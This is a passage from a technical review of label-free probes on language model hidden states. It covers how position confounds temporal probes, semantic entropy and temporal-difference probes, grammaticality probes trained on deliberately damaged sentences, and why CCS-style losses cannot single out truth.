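*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where a concept and elapsed time are hard to separate even with true labels. The researchers built 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task one piece at a time. For example, a user wants to know how much money a bake sale will raise, and mentions six trays, 12 muffins per tray, a price of $2 and a quarter of the muffins set aside for donation. The question is underspecified until the user has given all four facts. The researchers trained linear probes on four models to detect whether a conversation was still underspecified.

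The probes had AUROCs of 0.925 to 0.935, but position relative to the total number of turns had an AUROC of 0.934 without any hidden states. The researchers had anticipated this problem, and in 21% of the conversations the user provides enough information before the last turn. This was too few to break the link between position and the label.

They then compared only conversations at the same turn. The probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.76 and 0.86, so some of the signal was independent of the turn number. But conversations had three to five turns, and the third turn is more likely to complete a three-turn conversation than a five-turn one. Relative position in the conversation was therefore still predictive, with AUROCs of 0.70, 0.88 and 0.86 at turns 2, 3 and 4.

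The probes could not have detected relative position directly, because it depends on how many turns will follow, and that information is not in the conversation so far. They may have picked up the size of the task from its content, and task size is closer to the intended concept. However, a classifier that used only the words in the user's messages reached 0.79 within turns, about the same as the probes' average of 0.79 to 0.81. The results therefore give no evidence that the hidden states add anything to the words.

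Probes trained on single questions, where no turns elapse, also failed to transfer to conversations. At the middle and late layers, where these probes worked best on single questions, their AUROCs on conversations were between 0.20 and 0.55 for three of the four models. One would expect better transfer if both kinds of probe measured missing information in general.

### Controls and their gaps

Some probes do pass tests for time. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ROM*, trained a probe to detect when a model keeps reasoning after it has already found a correct solution. From 61 worked answers to maths problems, they took the 20 tokens before and the 20 tokens after the end of the first correct solution, and computed their hidden states with Qwen3-8B. This probe was supervised, but the same checks apply to temporal probes:

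| Information available to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 85.9% |
| Position and text length only | 50.3% |
| Hidden states, position removed by regression | 86.4% |
| Hidden states at matched positions | 86.1% |
| Hidden states, boundaries swapped between texts | 48.5% |
| Single tokens and pairs of tokens only | 63.4% |
| Hidden states, wording removed by regression | 84.6% |

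Position did not help distinguish the two sets of tokens, because each text reached its solution at a different point and the two sets were adjacent. The probe could still have been detecting the end of any solution, right or wrong, so Wang and colleagues applied it to tokens that followed wrong solutions. These tokens scored 0.36 on average, compared with 0.80 for tokens after correct solutions.

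If a researcher shuffles the labels, randomly choosing which passage in each training pair counts as later, the probe's accuracy on new pairs should fall to 50%. A higher score would point to a leak between training and test data. This check can't show whether a probe tracks severity or elapsed time, because shuffling breaks the labels' link with both severity and position. Kamiński and colleagues' probes fell to about 0.49 with shuffled labels, although position alone could match their original scores.

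Shuffling the passages before running them through the model is more informative, because it changes each passage's position but not its severity. If a probe's scores follow the new order, the probe is measuring position, as the directions of Pink and colleagues did on the shuffled novels. If the scores stay with the passages, the probe is not measuring position, but it could still be measuring calendar date, which also stays with each passage. Shuffling can also change the meaning of passages that refer to earlier ones.

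Comparing the third notes of different patients removes the effect of the note's number, but not the effect of its relative position, as the conversations show, or of any difference in date between the notes. It can also underrate a temporal probe, which may track each patient's severity correctly and still rank different patients badly. A better test would compare score changes over the same interval, such as from note 3 to note 5, in patients who deteriorated and patients who stayed stable. A probe that measured only the number of notes would give both groups the same increase.

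Running each passage through the model separately restarts its token positions at zero, so the amount of preceding text can no longer affect the score. De Boer and colleagues trained their video networks on randomly chosen segments for the same reason, which makes counting frames useless. But the last token's position now equals the passage's length, which can reveal elapsed time if later notes are longer. Cutting all passages to the same length solves this, though phrases such as "third follow-up" still indicate time. Removing the context may also remove information about the concept. For example, a note that reads "unchanged since last visit" gives little information about severity without the previous note.

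Sequences in which the concept falls help separate it from elapsed time. A severity probe should give lower scores as a patient recovers, while position and date continue to rise. Recoveries are therefore a particularly good test, because they can expose a probe that measures any kind of time that only moves forward. Someone has to confirm that the patients recovered, but only to test the probe. The test can still miss a probe that tracks something else that falls during recovery, such as the number of drugs mentioned in each note.

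Such sequences can also go into the training data. Of the 284 texts that Wang and colleagues used to train their full system, 273 contained a correct solution on the first attempt, so the system could have learned that any second attempt was redundant. They added texts in which the first attempt is wrong and the second is useful. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy with the system across five benchmarks rose from 67.7% to 68.3%, and its answers became shorter. For a temporal probe, someone must identify the sequences in which the concept falls and reverse or remove their targets, so the training then relies on human judgements of the concept.

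A text-only baseline is a simple classifier that learns the order of passages from their words alone. If it does as well as the probe, there is no evidence that the probe uses anything beyond vocabulary, which could include dates and standard phrases for a first or last visit. The probe may still have found the right concept, because words such as "severe" are good evidence of severity. If the probe does better, its advantage could still come from position, which the words do not show. For Wang and colleagues' probe, the gap between the classifier's 63.4% and the probe's 85.9% is convincing mainly because position had already failed as an explanation.

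### Why removing time can remove the concept

Another option is to delete time from the hidden states before training the probe. If u is a direction of length 1 that represents position, the calculation is

h_new = h − (h·u)u

A probe trained on h_new cannot use anything along u. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for removing a quantity from the hidden states so that no linear classifier can recover it, while changing the states as little as possible. A nonlinear probe might still recover the quantity, and removing position does not remove calendar date.

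A more serious difficulty is that the concept also changes with time, which is why a temporal ranking loss works at all. To prevent linear classifiers from recovering time, a method has to reduce the covariance between the hidden states and time to zero. This means removing every direction that contributes to the covariance, including any that do so because they encode the concept.

In the example with two numbers, severity and position both rise by 1 per note on average, so they have the same covariance with time. The direction to delete is therefore (1, 1), which weights severity and position equally. Once it is deleted, a linear probe can use only the difference between severity and position. This difference shows whether a patient is sicker than expected at that stage, but it stays flat for someone who deteriorates at the average rate. From one note to the next, it rises by 2 half the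 time and falls by 2 the other half, so a probe trained on order would have nothing to learn.

Using a removal formula that changes the hidden states less does not help if the probe is trained afterwards. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved that any two projections that delete the same directions lead to the same predictions from a linear probe fitted without a penalty on its weights. They also propose a method that removes one quantity while preserving the covariance of the hidden states with another. But using this method to protect severity would require severity ratings, so the probe would no longer be label-free.

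Wang and colleagues could remove position without losing accuracy because position was almost unrelated to what their probe detected. When the two are related, a researcher can estimate the position direction from text in which the concept does not change. The random nouns that Pink and colleagues used are suitable because they have no severity that could increase. In the two-number example, such text would give the direction (0, 1), and deleting that direction would leave severity intact. Pink and colleagues computed their directions for individual attention heads, so a researcher would have to estimate a new one at the probe's layer. Calendar date is harder to isolate because text whose subject matter does not change would also lack most of what makes its date recognisable.

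## Targets made from the model's outputs or from altered text

A probe's targets can come from the language model's own outputs, such as how much its answers to one question vary. A researcher can also damage a text and train the probe to tell the damaged version from the original. Neither approach depends on order in time, so elapsed time is less of a problem. But a probe trained on the model's outputs may learn to predict the model's judgments instead of the truth, and one trained on damaged text may learn to detect traces of the damage.

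### Semantic entropy probes

If someone asks a language model for the capital of France ten times, with some randomness in its word choice, it will probably name Paris every time. If the model has no good answer to a question, its ten replies may all differ. Semantic entropy measures how much the replies differ in meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer.

*Semantic Entropy Probes*, from 2024, samples ten answers and uses a second model to group them. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. With p_k for the share of answers in group k, the entropy is

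H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

If eight of ten answers fall in one group and two in another, H = −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50. H is 0 if all ten fall in one group, 0.69 if they split evenly between two groups, and 2.30 if each is in its own group.

Sampling ten answers to every new question takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the entropy from a single hidden state. They first reduced each entropy to "high" or "low", choosing the threshold that makes the values within each group as similar as possible. For entropies of 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0, the threshold lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The probe therefore outputs the probability that the entropy is high rather than an estimate of the entropy, although this probability can still be used to rank questions. Training the probe requires questions but no correct answers, so it is label-free.

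In the later layers, the probes separated high from low entropy with AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.95. They were only slightly less accurate at the last token of the question, before the model had generated anything. The researchers also gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, which is the entropy of an 8-to-2 split. The probe's scores also fell, although its training data contained no such passages.

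For Llama-2-7B, a probe could reach the high AUROC on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, just by recognising yes-or-no questions. BioASQ contains many of these questions, which tend to have low entropy because they allow few different answers.

### Entropy or correctness

These probes are meant to detect wrong answers. The researchers compared them with supervised probes trained on whether each answer was correct. On new questions from the training datasets, the two kinds performed about equally well, with the entropy probes' average AUROC between 2.0 points lower and 2.8 points higher, depending on the model and answer length. On datasets left out of training, the entropy probes scored 2.2 to 10.5 points higher. They performed worse than the entropy computed from ten samples.

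The researchers suggest that a correctness probe may learn which topics the model gets wrong in the training datasets, which may be useless on other datasets. Uncertainty is a property of the model itself, so it may be easier to read from hidden states. The entropy probes predicted entropy better than the correctness probes predicted correctness, which supports this explanation.

These results come from older models such as Llama-2 and Mistral 7B, and later results were less favourable. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROCs for detecting wrong answers were:

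| Dataset | Entropy from ten samples | Entropy probe | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| MedicalQA (medical exams) | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |

Each probe was trained and tested on the same dataset, so these figures are consistent with the earlier advantage on new datasets. Combining the two probes raised the averages to about 0.82, 0.73 and 0.66, so the entropy probe adds some information, mainly on TriviaQA.

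A more basic problem is that entropy measures how settled a model's answer is, so low entropy is evidence of truth only if the model's answers tend to vary more when they are wrong. Entropy is 0 whether a model gives the same right answer ten times or the same wrong one. Phillips and colleagues call these repeated errors "confidently wrong". *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) looked at questions that the model answered with a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false answer. The sampled answers all had the same meaning for 39% to 99% of these questions, depending on the dataset. Even a perfect entropy probe would give its lowest score to questions with such uniform answers.

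The "Semantic Entropy Probe" in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, is a supervised correctness probe despite its name, because it learns from answers marked as correct or hallucinated. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) keeps semantic entropy as the target and adapts it to computer code, grouping sampled programs by what they do.

### Temporal-difference learning

An entropy probe gets one target per question, but a probe trained by temporal-difference learning, a method from reinforcement learning, gets one for every token of an answer. At each token, this probe estimates how good the finished answer will be, and its target is its own estimate at the next token.

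In *The LLM Already Knows*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this method to estimate how difficult a question is for a particular model. Write V_t for the probe's estimate at token t and r for the final reward, a score for the finished answer. The errors are

δ_t = γV_{t+1} − V_t before the last token, and δ_T = γr − V_T at the last token T.

The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, reduces the weight of distant rewards. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors.

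Suppose γ is 1, the estimates for a three-token answer are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the reward is 1. The errors are then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The reward directly affects only the last estimate, while the first moves towards 0.6. Over many answers, information about the reward spreads back to the first estimate, which the probe makes before the model has generated anything. A low first estimate indicates a difficult question.

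The later estimates take no extra work to obtain, but they are not enough on their own, because without a reward, a probe that always outputs 0 would have no errors. Zhu and colleagues define the reward only as the quality of the finished answer. In their main experiments, it evidently comes from checking the model's final answer against the benchmark's answer key. Nobody rates the questions for difficulty, but the key is a set of human labels for truth, so the probe is not label-free.

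The reward could instead depend on whether an answer matches the model's most common answer. This would need no answer key, but the probe would learn consistency and miss confident errors, as semantic entropy does.

Zhu and colleagues used a small neural network as the probe and counted a question as easy if the model answered it correctly all three times. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which handles both images and text, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.67 on school maths problems to 0.94 on MMBench, a set of questions about images. Using the agreement between ten sampled answers instead gave AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.81 on the same two datasets.

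The probes transferred unevenly to new questions. A probe trained on science questions reached 0.89 on MMBench, but one trained on multi-step reasoning questions reached only 0.66 on common-sense questions. A probe trained on a Qwen model did no better than chance on a Llama model, which is unsurprising because different models arrange their hidden states differently.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained similar probes with an explicit reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They argue that a probe trained directly on the reward could rely on fixed features of the question, whereas temporal-difference learning makes it follow the course of the answer. However, question length, which is one such feature, predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.62 across four models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.67 for the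 probe. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, length was the better predictor on both benchmarks. The probe's apparent measure of difficulty may therefore partly reflect question length.

A second probe by Xu and colleagues predicts how each paragraph of an answer changes the chance of success. To get the targets, they had the model continue several times from each paragraph break and counted how often it reached the correct answer. If six of eight continuations succeeded before a paragraph and two of eight after it, the target would be −0.5 with γ = 1. Unlike a target based on order in time, this one falls when the model makes a mistake. When they used the probe to choose each next paragraph from four candidates, average accuracy on a maths benchmark was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. The counts require an answer key, much as the value axis required the researchers to know where each success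 occurred.

### Imitating the model's answers

A simpler way to use the model's outputs is to train a probe to reproduce them. In *FunDM*, Panchal (2026) did this with multiple-choice questions and a frozen Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. The full model reads a question with lettered options and assigns a probability to each letter. The probe reads hidden states from layer 24, one at the end of each option and one at the point where the answer would begin. It computes its own probabilities from these states. If p_i is the full model's probability for option i and q_i is the probe's, the loss is

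L = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If the model gives three options 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the probe gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.085. Because the formula does not include the correct answer, training pushes the probe's probability for the first option towards 0.7 even if the third option is correct.

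Panchal trained the probe on about 36,000 questions and tested it on eight other benchmarks. The full model's average accuracy was 75.7%, and the probe's was 74.7%, or 75.0% with an extra transformer layer. The probe needs only two-thirds of the model's layers, so it answered questions about 1.6 times as fast. Panchal used correct answers only indirectly, to choose the wording of the prompt, which raised the model's accuracy on validation questions from 57% to 74%.

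Panchal also trained the same probe on different targets. Average accuracy was 71.3% with correct answers, 73.5% with the model's top choices, and 74.7% with its full set of probabilities. With the extra layer, the order was the same but the differences were smaller. One likely reason the model's answers work better as targets, even though some are wrong, is that the hidden states already contain most of what determines them, so the probe has a simpler function to learn. The probabilities also show which wrong options are nearly as plausible as the top choice.

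The probe and the full model were similarly accurate, but they chose the same option on only about 88% of questions. Still, the probe's target comes from the model's outputs, so the probe tends to repeat the model's errors.

In a second experiment, a model's probabilities were badly calibrated but still useful for ranking. Panchal asked Qwen3-8B whether a coding agent's attempts to fix software problems would pass hidden tests. It gave "yes" the higher probability for 94% of attempts, although many of them failed. But when Panchal picked the attempt with the highest probability of "yes" for each of 100 problems, 74 of the picks passed, compared with about 55 for random picks. Probes trained to imitate these probabilities did about as well, but a probe score of 0.99 does not mean that an attempt has a 99% chance of passing.

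### Damaging sentences on purpose

Targets can also come from changing a text in a known direction. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for grammaticality in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper articles and books and damaged each in one of three ways:

- **Insertion:** they added one to five random words.
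- **Deletion:** they removed one to five words.
- **Shuffling:** they rearranged a stretch of five words.

One of the shuffled sentences reads "It was of you to make jolly up your mind to come." The researchers trained a linear probe on the hidden state of each sentence's last token, labelling the originals grammatical and the damaged versions ungrammatical. They chose the layer using held-out sentences of the same kind, so human judgements of grammar did not influence the choice.

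Some original sentences contain errors, and some damaged ones are still grammatical. Wang and colleagues checked the assumed labels by having Claude Opus 4.6 judge 5,000 sentences of each kind. Its judgments matched the labels for about 94% of the sentences.

It is debatable whether such a probe is label-free. By a strict test it is supervised, because the researchers know every target before the model reads a sentence, as with the happy and sad prompts earlier. But the targets record random edits, not anyone's opinion of a sentence. As with the order of a patient's X-rays, using them as a stand-in for the concept requires an assumption, here that random edits usually break the grammar.

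The tests used human-built benchmarks. BLiMP contains pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". CoLA and SyntaxGym contain sentences marked as acceptable or unacceptable. Wang and colleagues compared the probe with sentence probability, the average log probability that the model assigns to each token. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% confidence intervals were:

| Test | Sentence probability | Probe |
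|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, accuracy within pairs | 0.78 | 0.84–0.85 |
| BLiMP, AUROC over all sentences | 0.60–0.61 | 0.76 |
| CoLA, AUROC | 0.68–0.70 | 0.81–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, AUROC | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.66 |

Sentence probability works better within pairs because the two sentences are nearly the same. Across different sentences, it also reflects how rare the words are and how unusual the meaning is. These differences affect the probe less. However, sentence probability was more accurate than the probe in all six models on BLiMP pairs about ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can fill in.

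The probe also transferred to other languages, although it was trained only on English sentences. For Gemma-2-9B, its AUROC was 0.83 in Swedish, 0.70 in Japanese and 0.67 in Chinese, compared with 0.66, 0.59 and 0.58 for sentence probability. Within pairs of Dutch sentences, however, sentence probability did slightly better.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained supervised probes on BLiMP's labelled sentences. These probes detected the randomly damaged sentences with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98, whereas the probes trained on random damage reached only 0.71 to 0.79 on BLiMP. The difference makes sense because a sentence missing four words is more obviously wrong than one with "itself" in place of "themselves". Random damage therefore gives the probe some information about grammar but few examples of subtle errors.

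### Grammar, probability or traces of the edits

The probe could do well on its training data by spotting traces of the edits. Inserted words can be rare or capitalized in the middle of a sentence, and deletions can leave a stray space before a comma. BLiMP sentences such as "The cats licked itself" have none of these traces, so the results on BLiMP show that the probe learned more than how to spot them.

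The probe might instead have learned to detect odd sentences. Wang and colleagues tested this with pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", which are both grammatical but differ in plausibility. The probe did much worse than sentence probability on these pairs, as a grammar probe should.

Probability is harder to rule out, because damaging a sentence nearly always makes it less probable. On the three English benchmarks, the Spearman correlation between the probe's scores and sentence probability was between 0.09 and 0.47, so the two are far from identical. Adding sentence probability as an input also did not consistently improve the probe, but this may be because the hidden states already contain it. Another linear probe explained 51% to 68% of the variance in sentence probability from the last token's hidden state.

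*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes a more direct control: fitting a probe to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability would then fail on new sentences, while one that detected grammar should lose little accuracy.

Wang and colleagues treated grammaticality as yes or no, but random edits could also provide a graded target, since a sentence missing four words is usually worse than the same sentence missing one. The temporal ranking loss could then train a probe on the number of edits instead of the order in time. This would suit concepts that random edits reliably reduce, such as the coherence of an essay. It would not work for the severity of an illness, because deleting random words from a medical note does not make it describe a sicker patient. Someone would have to rewrite the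 note to do that, which would reintroduce a human judgement of severity.

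## Why the probe may find a different concept

A label-free loss rewards a property that the target concept has, such as opposite scores on opposite answers. Other concepts can have the same property, and the loss does not distinguish them from the target. With the CCS loss, a probe for any yes-or-no concept can achieve the lowest possible loss.

### Any yes-or-no feature satisfies the CCS loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved this in a few lines. They start with any feature h that assigns a 1 or a 0 to each question. h could be the correct answer, whether the question mentions an animal, or even the result of a coin toss. They then define a probe that gives the "Yes" text the score p⁺ = h and the "No" text the score p⁻ = 1 − h.

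- **Consistency:** 1 − p⁻ equals h, so (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² = (h − h)² = 0.
- **Confidence:** either h or 1 − h is 0, so min(p⁺, p⁻)² = 0.
- **Answer:** the combined score (p⁺ + (1 − p⁻))/2 equals h.

The loss cannot be negative, so this probe's loss of zero is the lowest possible. The probe answers each question with the value of h, which could be a coin toss. For 1,000 questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign the 1s and 0s. Each assignment has a probe with zero loss, but only one assignment matches the correct answers.

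Real probes never quite reach 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues also proved a version for imperfect scores. With their corrected confidence term, subtracting both of a pair's scores from 1 reverses the answer but leaves the loss unchanged. The total loss is a sum over pairs, so reversing the answers to any selection of questions this way doesn't change it either. Therefore, given any probe, every possible set of answers can be produced by a probe with the same loss.

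Both proofs assume that the probe can give any score to any text. They show that the wrong probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them.

### How much a linear probe rules out

Restricting the probe to a weighted sum does little to limit which features it can fit on the training questions. A linear probe with 4,096 weights, as for Llama-3-8B, can fit almost any yes-or-no feature of about 2,000 questions, even one assigned by coin toss, because each question supplies only two hidden states. Burns and colleagues fitted their probes on 600 questions from a typical dataset.

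The restriction does exclude one useless solution, recognising the word "Yes". After normalisation, the "Yes" states average zero, and so do the "No" states. A linear probe's scores before the sigmoid therefore have the same average, b, in both groups, so they cannot be positive for every "Yes" text and negative for every "No" text. A nonlinear probe can still separate the groups. For example, if the "Yes" states lie at −1 and 1 along some direction and the "No" states at −3 and 3, both groups average zero, but a small network can separate them perfectly by their distance from zero.

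Restricting the probe to be linear also helps on new questions. A probe that only memorised a random choice for each training pair would have a high loss on new pairs. To keep that loss low, a linear probe needs a direction along which the model's activations for the two halves of each pair fall on opposite sides. Truth can provide such a direction, but other features can too.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* explains how even an irrelevant word can produce opposite scores within a pair. Suppose both texts in a pair end with the same word, which is "Banana" in half the pairs and "Shed" in the other half. The word alone cannot produce opposite scores, but language models often also represent combinations of features. Let the hidden state contain three numbers, which are the answer (1 for "Yes", −1 for "No"), the word (1 for "Banana", −1 for "Shed") and the product of the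 two.

| Text | Hidden state | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", Banana | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| "No", Banana | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |
| "Yes", Shed | (1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) |
| "No", Shed | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |

The third number has opposite signs in the two halves of every pair. A linear probe that uses it can bring the loss close to zero while outputting "Yes" for every Banana question and "No" for every Shed question. Truth has the same form, since it depends on whether the asserted answer matches the correct one. A linear probe can use such a combination only if the model has already computed it, but a nonlinear probe can compute it if any trace of the answer survives normalisation, as in the example with unequal spreads.

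Nonlinear probes have an advantage when a concept follows a curve. If seven stages of an illness lie at equal steps around three quarters of a circle, no projection onto a straight line puts them in order, but a small network can learn to order them by angle. This flexibility is fairly safe with severity labels, because a test on held-out labels shows whether the network has learned the wrong thing. Without labels, the network could learn a different ordering that satisfies the loss equally well, even on new data, so the loss would not reveal the mistake. A linear probe is therefore the safer default when there are no labels, and a nonlinear one needs some further constraint.

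### When data determine a hidden variable

Such a constraint is strong enough if it makes the hidden variable identifiable, meaning that only one version of the variable fits the data, apart from harmless changes such as a different unit. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of methods for recovering hidden variables, called sources, from mixtures of them, such as the voices of two speakers recorded by two microphones. If each recording is a weighted sum of the voices, independence between the voices is generally enough to recover them, provided they don't follow a normal distribution.

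If the mixing can be any smooth, reversible function, independence is no longer enough to identify the sources. In a table of people's heights and weights, for example, we can replace each weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The percentile is independent of height, and together with height it still determines the weight. Height and this percentile could therefore be the two hidden sources, but so could weight and the percentile of height among people of the same weight. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) describes a general result of this kind, by which any observed variable could be one of the sources.

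Order in time can remove the ambiguity. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, cut a recording into segments and train a network to tell which segment each moment came from. To do this, the network has to represent whatever differs between segments. They proved that its last hidden layer then contains a fixed function of each source, such as its square, mixed only by weighted sums that ordinary ICA can undo. The proof requires that:

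- the sources are independent, their distributions differ between segments in a particular mathematical form, and the mixing is smooth and reversible;
- the network's last layer has as many outputs as the data has dimensions;
- the sources vary across segments in sufficiently different ways, which takes at least one more segment than there are sources.

It also assumes unlimited data and a network that learns the task perfectly. In an important special case, which includes normally distributed sources whose variance changes, the data determine each source except for how its scale is stretched and which end is high. This fixes the order of the items, which is about as much as one could want for a graded concept.

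A related method by Hyvärinen and Morioka trains a network to distinguish real pairs of neighbouring moments from randomly matched ones, so it relies on persistence instead of differences between segments. Hyvärinen and colleagues generalised both methods to any additional variable that affects the sources, including a class label. Their main condition is that this variable affects the sources strongly and in varied ways. With n sources, the variable needs at least 2n + 1 different values.

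The temporal ranking loss has no such guarantee. It uses only the order in which passages occurred. Severity and elapsed time can change together, which would violate the third condition above. Even where the theorems apply, the recovered sources are unnamed, and someone still has to identify which one is severity.

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to extend these guarantees to language models in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*. They assume that a hidden state is a weighted sum of concepts, and that each concept is a weighted sum of concepts at earlier tokens, other concepts at the same token, and independent noise. The concepts' probability distribution must be smooth and positive everywhere, the past must influence them in sufficiently varied ways, and the links between them must be sparse. Under these conditions, the data determine the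 concepts up to their order and scale. If linked concepts at the same token also have different earlier causes, the data determine the links too.

On artificial data that met the assumptions, the recovered concepts correlated with the true ones at about 0.9, in up to 1,024 dimensions. One earlier method ran out of memory above 200 dimensions. Song and colleagues then trained their method on hidden states from Pythia-160m. It found plausible links, such as one from "appeals" to "affirmed" in American legal texts.

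The results on Pythia are weaker evidence for identifiability because nobody knows the model's true concepts. The theory also requires the mixing to be reversible. That fits the version with 768 features, the length of Pythia's hidden states, but most of the published examples come from a version with 3,072 features, so the guarantee does not directly apply to them. Song and colleagues acknowledge that language models are not internally linear and defend linearity as a workable approximation.

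### Inserted words and a character's opinions

When the loss does not single out a concept, which concept the probe finds depends largely on salience. CCS and its principal-component alternative tend to find the feature along which the two halves of the pairs differ most. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distracting features to film reviews, questions about a passage, and topic classification. They used Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and an instruction-trained version of T5, and fitted each probe from 50 random starts.

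The first distraction was the word "Banana" or "Shed", added at random to the end of both texts in a pair. With Chinchilla and film reviews, accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. The principal component predicted the inserted word instead, as did a method that sorts the differences into two clusters. CCS predicted the word perfectly from many, but not all, of its random starts. This is an extreme test, because the probe reads the hidden state at the inserted word. Even so, in one of the three datasets used with Chinchilla, the text's topic remained more prominent than the inserted word, and the principal component still found the topic.

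A more realistic version of the experiment inserted a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with the opinion chosen at random. The unsupervised probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention was enough for Chinchilla and the original T5, but the instruction-trained T5 needed repeated mentions to show a similar effect.

In another experiment, the prompt contained worked examples in which Alice classifies topics correctly, except that she gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt never gave her opinion of the text in question. With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies, while doing well on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic.

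Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to have the same problem, because a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Burns has argued that only a few features should behave like beliefs, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues reply that representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. Their experiments do not settle this because, as they point out, the probe in the second experiment may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice, rather than anything about Alice's beliefs.

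### Cluster normalisation

If a distracting feature divides the questions into groups, one remedy is to normalise each group separately. The method in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* averages the two hidden states of each pair, clusters these averages, and then normalises the "Yes" and "No" states within each cluster.

In the example with three numbers, the pair averages are (0, 1, 0) for Banana questions and (0, −1, 0) for Shed questions, so they form two clusters. Every "Yes" state in the Banana cluster has a product of 1, so subtracting the cluster's average removes the product. Truth remains as long as the cluster contains questions with both answers.

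The researchers tested the method mainly on Mistral-7B, using film reviews with the same kinds of distraction:

| Method | Random words | Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Principal component | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Principal component with cluster normalisation | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Supervised probe | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The gains are large in three of the four comparisons, but the probes still perform worse than supervised probes. The distractions were also weaker than Farquhar and colleagues had found. Few of Mistral's CCS probes followed Alice's opinion, and the experiment with Alice's dislike of capitalism did not replicate on any of three models.

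Cluster normalisation does not help when the wording of the prompt changes how the model represents truth. On a set of true and false claims, CCS scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 with an introduction about a careful Professor Smith. With cluster normalisation, the scores were 0.65 and 0.76. Farquhar and colleagues had seen a similar effect with Chinchilla, and they note that there is no principled way to choose the prompt.

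### A concept outside the leading components

The target concept can also be hard to find when it has no obvious rival. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 represents the choice between short-term and long-term options. In one dataset, the options contain no words about time. A question about what an organisation should focus on, for example, offers "Firefighting and troubleshooting" or "Culture-building and capability development".

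A supervised linear probe distinguished short-term from long-term options with 99.2% accuracy at layer 26, on pairs left out of training. With shuffled labels, accuracy was about 50% at every layer. The probe also scored above 95% on a second dataset, whose options do mention time, such as "this quarter" and "20 years". Yet the first two principal components of the first dataset showed no visible separation between the two kinds of option, and the largest component explained only 2% to 5% of the variance. In the second dataset the separation was clear, apparently because of the difference in vocabulary.

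An unsupervised method that relied on these two components would therefore miss a direction that a supervised probe reads almost perfectly. But Rios-Sialer and colleagues did not test CCS, and they analyzed hidden states rather than the differences within contrast pairs. Taking those differences cancels much of the unrelated variance. Lower-ranked components might also contain the concept. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), supervised probes built from the difference between two groups' averages worked about as well on the first 64 components as on the full hidden states. That result concerns a different concept, and an unsupervised method would still need a way to find the direction within those 64 components.

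### A broader test of unsupervised probes

Canavan and colleagues tested whether combining many directions, or adding labels from an easier task, could solve the problem. They argue that earlier evaluations were too favourable because truth was the most salient feature, the training sets were balanced, and every question had an answer. They built datasets without these advantages and compared the following methods, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters:

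| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Compares the model's probabilities for the two answers |
| Bootstrapped prompting | Adds examples labelled by the model itself, over several rounds |
| CCS, principal component | Fit a probe to unlabelled contrast pairs |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Learns from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger |
| Combined probe | Adds the loss on these easy labels to the CCS loss |
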